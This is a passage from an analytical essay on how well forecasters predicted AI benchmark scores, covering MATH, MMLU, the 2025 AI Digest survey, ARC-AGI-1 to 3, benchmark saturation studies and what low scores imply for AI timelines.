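For MMLU, he noticed that Chinchilla had the best overall score, but Minerva did much better on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would give about 74%, without any new invention.

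| Forecast made in summer 2022 for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's median for MMLU was lower than the score Steinhardt could in theory get by combining two published models. Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did. Their median for MATH was later 76.3%, with a lower quartile of 70.7%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. This time the result was slightly below the range they considered likely.

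Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his totals. The new record on MATH came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. He attributes about 11 points of the gain to a model that was larger, better trained and trained on more data, and about 8 points to training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracts a point because the model was trained on less mathematical text than Minerva. He had forgotten that new models usually have more training data and that they can be worse than their predecessors in some respects. A better way of choosing among solutions added about 10 points, but it didn't count because it used data that the rules excluded. His median was close partly because some of these errors cancelled out.

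The method seems good, but this was an easier test than the one in 2021. The MATH score was already 50%, a level at which small changes in ability show up and known weaknesses are easy to list. Listing them would have been much harder in August 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had found support in their early experiments for extra mathematical training but not for written-out solutions, so a careful forecaster would probably have given little weight to written-out solutions, one of the methods behind Minerva's score.

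### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would do in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience with AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, which made the group more bullish than most forecasters. The survey covered five benchmarks, including OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised several of the starting scores.

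| Benchmark | Best score at first | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are much more accurate than those of 2021. The largest error in log odds is 1.0, on Cybench, compared with 1.9 on MATH in the Hypermind contest. OSWorld's score is hard to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July and some of the rest depend on live websites.

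Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts for the cybersecurity test Cybench. Some ignored the trend and argued that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be useful to attackers. The reported score still more than doubled.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suit its programming tasks and that companies train for them. Some also argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the "steep part of the s-curve". But a logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, and the starting score of 71.7% was already well past that point. Reaching the forecast 88% would have required a rise of 1.1 in log odds, and the actual rise was 0.5.

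Flawed tasks probably did not stop the rise in scores, because Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. Still, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. The median forecaster expected a single system to score slightly higher than that.

The curves fitted by Pimpale and colleagues made nearly the same errors as the survey respondents, with forecasts of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the curves gave 0.73, while the survey's median of 1.1 was much closer to the actual score. Some respondents with the highest RE-Bench forecasts had argued that its tasks give fast feedback and that reasoning models should be good at them, which a curve based on release dates doesn't take into account.

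### FrontierMath before and after the jump

FrontierMath is the only benchmark in the survey that started near zero. Its overall median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but this was partly a coincidence, because it combined forecasts made before and after o3 raised the score from 2% to 24%. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high.

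o3 raised the score by 2.7 in log odds within about a month of the benchmark's release. The score rose by only another 0.8 in all of 2025. Someone who projected the initial pace forward would have expected saturation by spring. o3's 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, never got more than 18.7% from o3. Starting from 18.7%, the rise during 2025 was 1.1, still far slower than the initial jump.

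The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics seemed likely to solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems. In hindsight, the analyst says that these levels do not cleanly separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. Faulty problems in the first version, which limited the highest possible score to about 57%, are another likely reason the score fell short of the forecast.

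The survey also let people give 80% intervals. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But everyone was forecasting the same five results, so one more surprise like Minerva could have made these percentages much lower. Only 58% of the intervals for the combined revenue of three AI companies contained the result, which was nearly twice the median forecast.

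It is hard to say how much of the improvement since 2021 came from forecasters learning. The 2025 group probably knew more about AI than typical Hypermind forecasters did, and most of its benchmarks started at 24% or more. AI Digest has run another survey for 2026, which should resolve at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute has been setting up a panel to ask the same experts for predictions repeatedly, which could separate learning from changes in who takes part.

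### Which mistakes did forecasters make?

Forecasters probably erred partly because of anchoring, which means staying too close to a number they had just seen. When the current score is near zero, predicting a gain of even a few points feels bold. A forecast of 12.7%, for example, is nearly twice a score of 6.9%. Someone who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores, but nobody tested this. The FrontierMath forecasts are also consistent with anchoring, since they were too low when people saw a score of 2% and too high when they saw 24%.

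A forecaster can counter anchoring by checking how far other benchmarks have moved from similar scores. A commenter on the results pointed out that, before the contest, scores on the word-prediction test LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters could have learned from this that such a rise was possible, though one example isn't enough to establish a base rate.

Some forecasters also made the mistake of assuming that whatever is hard for people must be far off for AI. Steinhardt expected MATH to stay hard for models, and some of the Cybench forecasters reasoned in the same way. A test's difficulty for people gives some information about its difficulty for AI, but it doesn't reliably show which tasks AI will find harder. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted dates for many milestones. Games and robotics then progressed more slowly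 than the researchers expected, and language and programming progressed faster. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

Besides setting their medians too low, forecasters gave intervals that were too narrow. Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 had an 80% interval from 55% to 90%, which is a rise of 0.2 to 2.2 in log odds over a year. Starting from 6.9%, the same range of rises would have given an interval from 8% to 40%, with a median of 17%. Minerva's 50.3% would still have been surprising, but much less so than it was to people who had nearly ruled out 20%.

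The interval from 8% to 40% is also lopsided, with 9 points below the median and 23 above. Forecasters who think in percentage points tend to add and subtract similar amounts, so when the median is near zero, they set the upper end of the interval too low. Lifland said he would have put more weight on high scores if Hypermind had let him combine several distributions, for example one for steady progress and another for a breakthrough.

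Such a combination also allows for untried methods, the hardest source of error to correct because nobody can list inventions that don't exist yet. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had given an 80% chance that MATH scores would rise slowly, to between 7% and 20%, and a 20% chance that some new method would raise them to between 20% and 60%. The median would still have been about 15%, close to Hypermind's 12.7%, but the 95th percentile would have been about 50%, almost exactly Minerva's score.

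## What happened on the ARC-AGI tests?

A new method also ended one of the longest runs of near-zero scores in AI, on a test called ARC-AGI-1 that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, so familiarity with the format may have helped.

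A straight line in log odds would have predicted far slower progress on ARC-AGI than actually occurred. GPT-3 scored 0%, which has no finite log odds, so fitting the line requires substituting a small positive score. The line reaches 50% in 2027 if that score is 0.1%, and in 2029 if it is 0.5%.

However, the highest score by any system was never as low as the language models' scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations scored about 20% in a 2020 contest. In the 2024 contest, a system that kept training while it took the test reached 53.5%. o3's 75.7% was a rise of 1.0 in log odds from that score, compared with 4.1 from GPT-4o's 5%. This comparison is rough because the contest used different private puzzles, but anyone who followed only language models would have missed good evidence that machines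 could solve these puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder set in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, from that April, reports that o4-mini at high effort answered only 11 of the 120 private puzzles and got two of those (18%) right. The score is 1.7% if unanswered puzzles count as failures. ARC Prize warned that such partial results were unrepresentative.

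The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, as listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. All four used systems that can run offline. The winning score rose by 3.5 in log odds from 2025 to 2026.

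The time people need to solve the tasks would have predicted the gap between the two tests fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that tasks that take people ten times as long require about 0.6 more units of capability, or 1.1 years of progress. o3 passed 75% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and commercial models passed 75% on ARC-AGI-2 between 12 and 18 months later. However, this is only one pair of tests, and the paper's estimate is based mostly on software tasks.

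Some of the rise probably came from practice on similar puzzles. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC puzzles use, although its prompt included neither the codes nor the name of the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles. The paper suggests that developers, intentionally or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer very new to the models.

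### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Twenty-five games are public and deliberately easier. ARC Prize uses 55 of the others to test frontier models and keeps the remaining 55 for its contest.

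ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score is 100% because ARC Prize had about ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Individual players did not finish every game they tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that they finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on those games. The gap between a typical person and the best model was therefore still very wide, but about half as wide as the announcement implied.

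As with ARC-AGI-1, a specialised system led language models early on. In a 2025 preview contest, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen won with 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying very many actions.

### Squared efficiency

The official score penalises that kind of trial and error. For each level of a game that a model completes, the score is

level score = (h / a)²

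where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a median successful player took. (If h/a is above 1.15, it counts as 1.15.) A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, one that takes five times as many earns 4%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The last case can't arise in an official test, because ARC Prize stops the model at five times the human number to save money, and the level then earns nothing.

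Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that completes only the first level, at human speed, scores 6.7%. If it did this in 4 of the 55 test games and failed everything else, its overall score would be about 0.5%.

The squaring alone cannot explain the launch scores. A model that finished every level within the action limit would score at least 4%, so a model below 1% must have left most levels unfinished. It may have failed some only because it ran out of actions.

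In April, ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more lenient. It began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, which had let one lucky player set the standard. It also raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize estimated that scores rose by about half a percentage point, which is a large change for scores near zero. The revised table has Claude Opus 4.6 in first place at launch with 0.50%, nearly double the 0.26% in the announcement. The two figures may not refer to the same model, but if they do, the new rule alone added 0.7 in log odds.

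### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores did not improve at first. On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The table shows later results on the private games. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving the model's earlier reasoning.

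| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The second column exists largely because OpenAI complained. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

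GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after two settings were changed, and the model produced a sixth as much output. One setting retained its reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it.

Those two scores come from the easier public games, so comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% is misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is misleading for the same reason. If the settings had raised the log odds as much on the private games as on the public ones, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 25% there, a little below Opus 5. That comparison is also uncertain, because people disagree about whether the official tests of Claude already used similar features.

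Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. ARC Prize now reports scores for both the standard harness and the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort testers allowed it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning effort, and each run cost less than the standard run at the same setting.

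### How well would a straight line have worked?

In log odds, the best score rose from −5.3 at launch to −2.5 (7.8%) on 9 July. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% around 10 October, or on 22 September if it starts from the announcement's 0.26%. The first score above 50% came on 2 September, so the forecast would have been three to five weeks late, which is very good for one made from such a low score.

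| Date in 2026 | Line through 0.50% and 7.8% | New score, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 11% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | 27% | 62.7% |
| 9 November | 69% | 81.2% |

The main reason for caution is that we are choosing the two points after seeing the result. A line drawn on 1 May, through 0.50% and 0.43%, would have sloped downwards and never reached 50%. A line from 1 May to 9 July reaches 50% on 4 September, which is almost exactly right, but a forecaster in July had no reason to ignore the launch score. Depending on the points chosen, the method could have given a date in September, a date in October or no date.

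The line also doesn't distinguish between harnesses. It gives 27% for 2 September, when the actual scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. Log odds are a natural scale for a success rate, but this score is a weighted average of squared efficiencies. Near zero, squaring doubles how much a given proportional gain in efficiency raises the log odds. A forecaster would have had to decide whether to correct for that, and whether to use the old or new scoring rule for the first point.

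At least one person, Alberto, publicly forecast a date. In July, he wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" would have ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year. The forecast was half joking, but it did well. With the adapter, saturation took less than two months. With the standard harness, the best score in Faisal's account of the December results is still 81.2%, and the lead model is well ahead of the next.

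Besides the line, Alberto had a better reason in ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol's games, which found that the model nearly always worked out the basic mechanics and then failed at planning. He concluded that getting to 50% now depended on the harness rather than on a smarter model. Within weeks, OpenAI's experiment supported much of this.

### Metric, harness and model

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions, because even a model that could solve a game might need far more exploration than a person. In September it instead reported a "binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

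If a model either fails a level or completes it at human speed, squaring barely changes its score, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Astra's score would have been close to 100% even if ARC Prize had counted only completed levels. The squaring may have lowered the scores of weaker models that finished levels slowly, but it didn't cause the final jump. The weights on later levels probably made the rise steeper. In a five-level game, the last three levels are worth 80% of the score, so a model that understands the game well enough to finish it earns most of its points there.

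The effects of the harness and the model are harder to separate. The table uses cases in which only one of them changed, on the assumption that September's standard harness works like July's official one.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Score | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% to 38.3% | 1.4 |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, private games | 62.7% to 98.6% | 3.7 |
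| Model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, private games | 7.8% to 62.7% | 3.0 |

Scores rose 91 points, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 98.6%. If we change the model first and then the harness, the model accounts for 55 points and the harness for 36. If we change the harness first, using the estimate of 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness accounts for about 18 points and the model for 73. The splits differ because the better harness helped the better model more, so neither is the correct one, but the model had a large effect in both. These scores don't show how much of the model's gain came from general ability and how much from training on similar games.

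Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 still differ very widely. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.4% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released nine days later, has 2.8%. Scores on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, would not have reliably predicted the order. GPT-5.6 leads Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 by 92.5% to 83.9%, but trails it on ARC-AGI-3 by 7.8% to 72.4%. The table seems to list each model's best score in either harness, so the harness may explain part of that reversal.

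### Warnings from custom harnesses

There was already evidence at launch that models could learn these games. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, but that specially built harnesses did not carry over to new games and could not be used to measure general progress.

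That was a sensible reason to keep such harnesses off the official leaderboard, but a forecaster could still have learned from them. By July, when the official record was 7.8%, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. The score is somewhat inflated, because they reran any game below 80% with the stronger model and kept the better result, and they could study the public games in advance. But each game's score is capped at 100%, so to average 98.98% over 25 games they must have scored at least 74% on every game, including BP35.

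## How often does a low score stay low?

A list of benchmarks that saturated doesn't show how often low scores stay low, because it leaves out the benchmarks that didn't saturate. ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, and cases like this give the impression that every hard benchmark soon saturates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that people could once cite tests that models failed as evidence of what AI couldn't do, but were running out of such tests by early 2026. The post may well be right about this.

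### Ten benchmarks that started near zero

The table covers ten benchmarks on which the best language model initially scored under 10%. It gives a range of dates where the published scores don't establish an exact one, and a dash where they don't establish even a range.

| Benchmark | First score | Reached 50% | Months taken | Reached 90% | Best known score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 7.3% (2016) | 49% within a year | about 12 | – | at least 86.4% |
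| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (2020) | December 2024 | about 54 | – | at least 87.5% |
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | June 2022 | 15 | by January 2025 | 99.2% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 1% (March 2023) | by January 2025 | up to 22 | – | at least 87% |
| SWE-bench | 2.0% (October 2023) | by December 2024 | up to 14 | January–June 2026 | 95.5% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2.0% (November 2024) | January–June 2026 | 14–19 | – | at least 87% |
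| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025) | February–April 2026 | 13–14 | not yet | 65.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 2% (April 2025) | December 2025–June 2026 | 8–14 | June–December 2026 | 92.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | not yet | over 12 | not yet | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | September 2026 | 5 | September 2026 | 100% |

Some of these records combine scores from different versions of a test. SWE-bench's first score is Claude 2's on the original tasks, while the later ones are from a screened subset called SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on that subset. FrontierMath's 87% is from the revised version. For MATH, the 99.2% that Akhtar and colleagues list is o3's score on the 500-problem version. LAMBADA's 86.4% is GPT-3's score from 2020. ARC-AGI-3 reached 90% only with the provider adapter.

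Low scores rarely stayed low for long. Nine of the ten benchmarks reached about 50%, counting LAMBADA's 49%, typically after 14 or 15 months. The exception is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% on it after about a year. Language models stayed near zero for years on only one of the ten, ARC-AGI-1.

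Reaching 90% is another matter. Only ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 clearly did so within two years.

Models still fail some tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Both results are from late 2026, so nobody knows yet whether they will last. They also depend on human judgement, unlike most of the benchmarks in the table, and a pass-or-fail standard doesn't show how close the models came.

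Other current tests are hard, but their scores are not near zero. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the best scores in November were 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge, and 53.9% on a test of business automation.

### Humanity's Last Exam slowed down

Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3%, which was hardly above chance. Scale AI reports that 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. If each of those had four options, guessing would earn about 6% overall, but some have many more, so the actual figure is lower.

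The exam's designers nevertheless wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Models passed that mark only a few months late. OpenAI's deep research agent, which can search the web, had scored 26.6% by February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% in July. The record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science, but by April LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1%.

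Since then the scores have hardly moved. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7%, Mythos 5 64.5%, and the later Fable 5.1 65.0%, according to R&D World and Vellum. Without tools, the scores rose a little more, from 56.8% to 59.0% to 60.9%. In log odds, the record score rose by 2.2 in the exam's first six months and by 0.8 in about the next year.

Safety filters explain little of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that 9% of the exam's questions triggered a switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model. But Mythos 5, the same model without the extra filters, scored less than a point higher with tools. Faulty answer keys may limit scores to not far above 65%, although Live Science's figure of about 90% for experts in their own fields suggests a higher limit. The remaining questions may also be much harder. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who assumed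 the pace of early 2025 would continue would have expected saturation long ago.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked at many more benchmarks, but at only one point in each one's history. For each benchmark they took the scores of the five best models and calculated a saturation index:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the difference is small compared with its standard error. On the 500-problem version of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the standard error was 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The 29 benchmarks that the paper calls highly saturated have an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of them have an index of at least 0.9.

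The paper defines saturation as similar scores close to the ceiling, but its index measures only how similar the scores are. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top models are always close to it. LiveBench, which its maintainers regularly update, has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%. Humanity's Last Exam had an index of only 0.22 when the top five scores were 11.4 points apart. The same formula gives 0.98 for the three Anthropic scores with tools that Vellum lists (65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%), even though those models still miss about a third of the questions. Scores on some of the 29 may therefore have stopped improving before the benchmark was solved, as Akhtar and colleagues' slides show once happened with ARC-AGI-1.

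The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated the noise. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so 500 questions counted as about 22. If all 500 counted, the index for MATH would be 0.14 instead of 0.92. The order of the benchmarks is nearly the same under both methods (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the paper's five categories.

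Age and test-set size predicted the index most consistently. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. With the same scores, quadrupling the number of questions squares the index, so 0.7 becomes 0.49.

Keeping test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks showed no detectable difference either, and those two groups were similar in size and age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

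### What a snapshot says about speed

The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant. Even if it were, data from a single point in time couldn't show that nearly half of all benchmarks saturate within two years and that few of the rest do so later.

In a single snapshot, a 2018 benchmark that saturated in one year looks the same as one that took seven. A benchmark's launch year also determines its age, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The models tested on the new benchmarks in their first two years were much stronger than those tested on the old ones in theirs, so the old benchmarks don't show what will happen to the new ones as they age.

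The sample also probably leaves out old tests that developers dropped after solving them, because most benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports from 2022 to 2025. This would make old benchmarks look less saturated than they are. The snapshot does show that many benchmarks stop distinguishing between the top models while still young. To measure how quickly benchmarks saturate, researchers need dated scores for each one from its launch.

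### Which benchmarks leave a record?

Dated scores have selection problems of their own, and most of them make saturation look faster than it is.

Benchmark designers aim just beyond what current models can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. A test that starts at 80% leaves too little room for improvement, while one that starts in the recommended range is by design within reach of the next improvement in models. The paper also describes a more extreme idea from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, of writing questions so hard that even much better models would score zero. If more designers did this, the table would probably contain more long periods of flat scores.

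Screening questions against current models also makes scores rise somewhat on a later run, even if the models haven't improved. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each question in a pool, and the designers discard the ones it solves on one attempt, it scores 0% on the remaining questions in that run. It would score about 10% on a second run. Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of screening, so part of the early rise in its scores may not have come from better models.

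Developers then train towards the tests that become famous, which a University of Sydney (2026) article compares to cramming for an exam. Krakauer notes that designers respond to the models and laboratories respond to the benchmarks, a feedback loop that human intelligence tests don't have. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and its saturation once they allowed for its age. But most of their benchmarks were already prominent enough to appear in several developers' reports, so the finding is weak evidence about obscure ones.

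Obscure and abandoned benchmarks often have no later scores at all. Akhtar and colleagues left out BIG-bench because its leaderboard wasn't current enough. A forecaster would want those later scores because in 2022 no model could beat chance on many of BIG-bench's multi-step tasks. New versions of a benchmark also interrupt its record of scores. R&D World's June figures include 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but by November Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* used Terminal-Bench 4.0, along with a "Hard Subset" of the physics test CritPt.

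Finally, people are more likely to remember a sudden jump, like Minerva's on MATH, than three models in a row scoring about 65% on Humanity's Last Exam. The ten benchmarks in the table are mostly ones people thought worth writing about, so the table probably overstates how often low scores rise.

### Using the table as a base rate

Suppose a new benchmark appears in December 2026 and the best model scores 2%. How likely is a score of 50% within two years?

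The Remote Labor Index is too recent to count. Of the other nine benchmarks, eight reached that level in time (again counting LAMBADA) and ARC-AGI-1 did not, which gives 89%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for so few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 9/11, or 82%. The 95% interval from eight successes in nine is roughly 52% to nearly 100%, and even that is too narrow, because the cases aren't independent. Reasoning models raised the scores on several of them at about the same time.

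A forecast should also allow for benchmarks that left no record. Suppose there were nine of these, matching the nine recorded ones, and that they started just as low. If a third of them would have reached 50% in two years, the combined rate is 11/18, or 61%. If none would have, it is 44%. An estimate of about 70% seems reasonable, though anything from 45% to 90% is hard to rule out. The estimate should be higher for a prominent test that a program can mark, and lower for one that relies on human judgement.

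The base rate for reaching 90% is much lower. FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index are still undecided. The score on Humanity's Last Exam is 65% and will almost certainly not reach 90% by January 2027. That leaves two successes in eight, or 30% after the same correction. So a forecaster who sees a score of 2% on a new benchmark should expect a large rise within two years, but not saturation.

### Has saturation become faster?

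The five benchmarks in the table that started before 2024 took a median of about 15 months to reach 50%, and the five that started later took about 14. MATH and SWE-bench each took more than two years to reach 90%, while ARC-AGI-2 took at most 20 months and ARC-AGI-3 took five months. But Humanity's Last Exam has not reached 90% after nearly two years. Ten benchmarks are too few to show whether newer ones saturate faster.

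There is better evidence that scores on any given test now rise faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, where a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%, that rise would take 11 months at the faster pace and 26 months at the slower one. If the time from a benchmark's launch to a 50% score has barely changed despite this, it is probably because designers have made tests harder about as fast as models have improved.

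## What does a low score say about timelines and about dangerous abilities?

When a new benchmark defeats every model, some people take this as a sign that advanced AI is far off. Their argument has two premises:

1. A benchmark on which the best model scores near zero will take a long time to solve.
2. If a benchmark takes a long time to solve, advanced AI is a long way off.

The first premise has usually been wrong. Of the nine benchmarks with near-zero early scores that are old enough to judge, eight reached about 50% within two years. A score of 2% is therefore weak evidence for long timelines, even if the second premise is true.

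But the failure of this argument doesn't show that advanced AI is near. That conclusion also requires assuming that an AI able to solve the benchmark will soon be able to do most other things. A model might solve every problem in a mathematics competition and still be useless for payroll work.

How much a solved benchmark should change someone's mind about timelines depends on how likely it was to be solved anyway. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all remote work by 2030, and thinks models would have a 90% chance of solving a certain benchmark this year if that is true. If the forecaster thinks they would have a 20% chance if it is false, seeing the benchmark solved should raise the 30% to 66%, but if the forecaster puts that chance at 60%, the 30% should rise only to 39%.

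A benchmark that stays unsolved can be stronger evidence. With the same numbers, a year of failure would lower the 30% to 5% in the first case and 10% in the second, because an AI on course to do nearly all remote work would probably have solved the benchmark by then. A low score on the day of release doesn't provide this evidence.

### Erdil and Lifland

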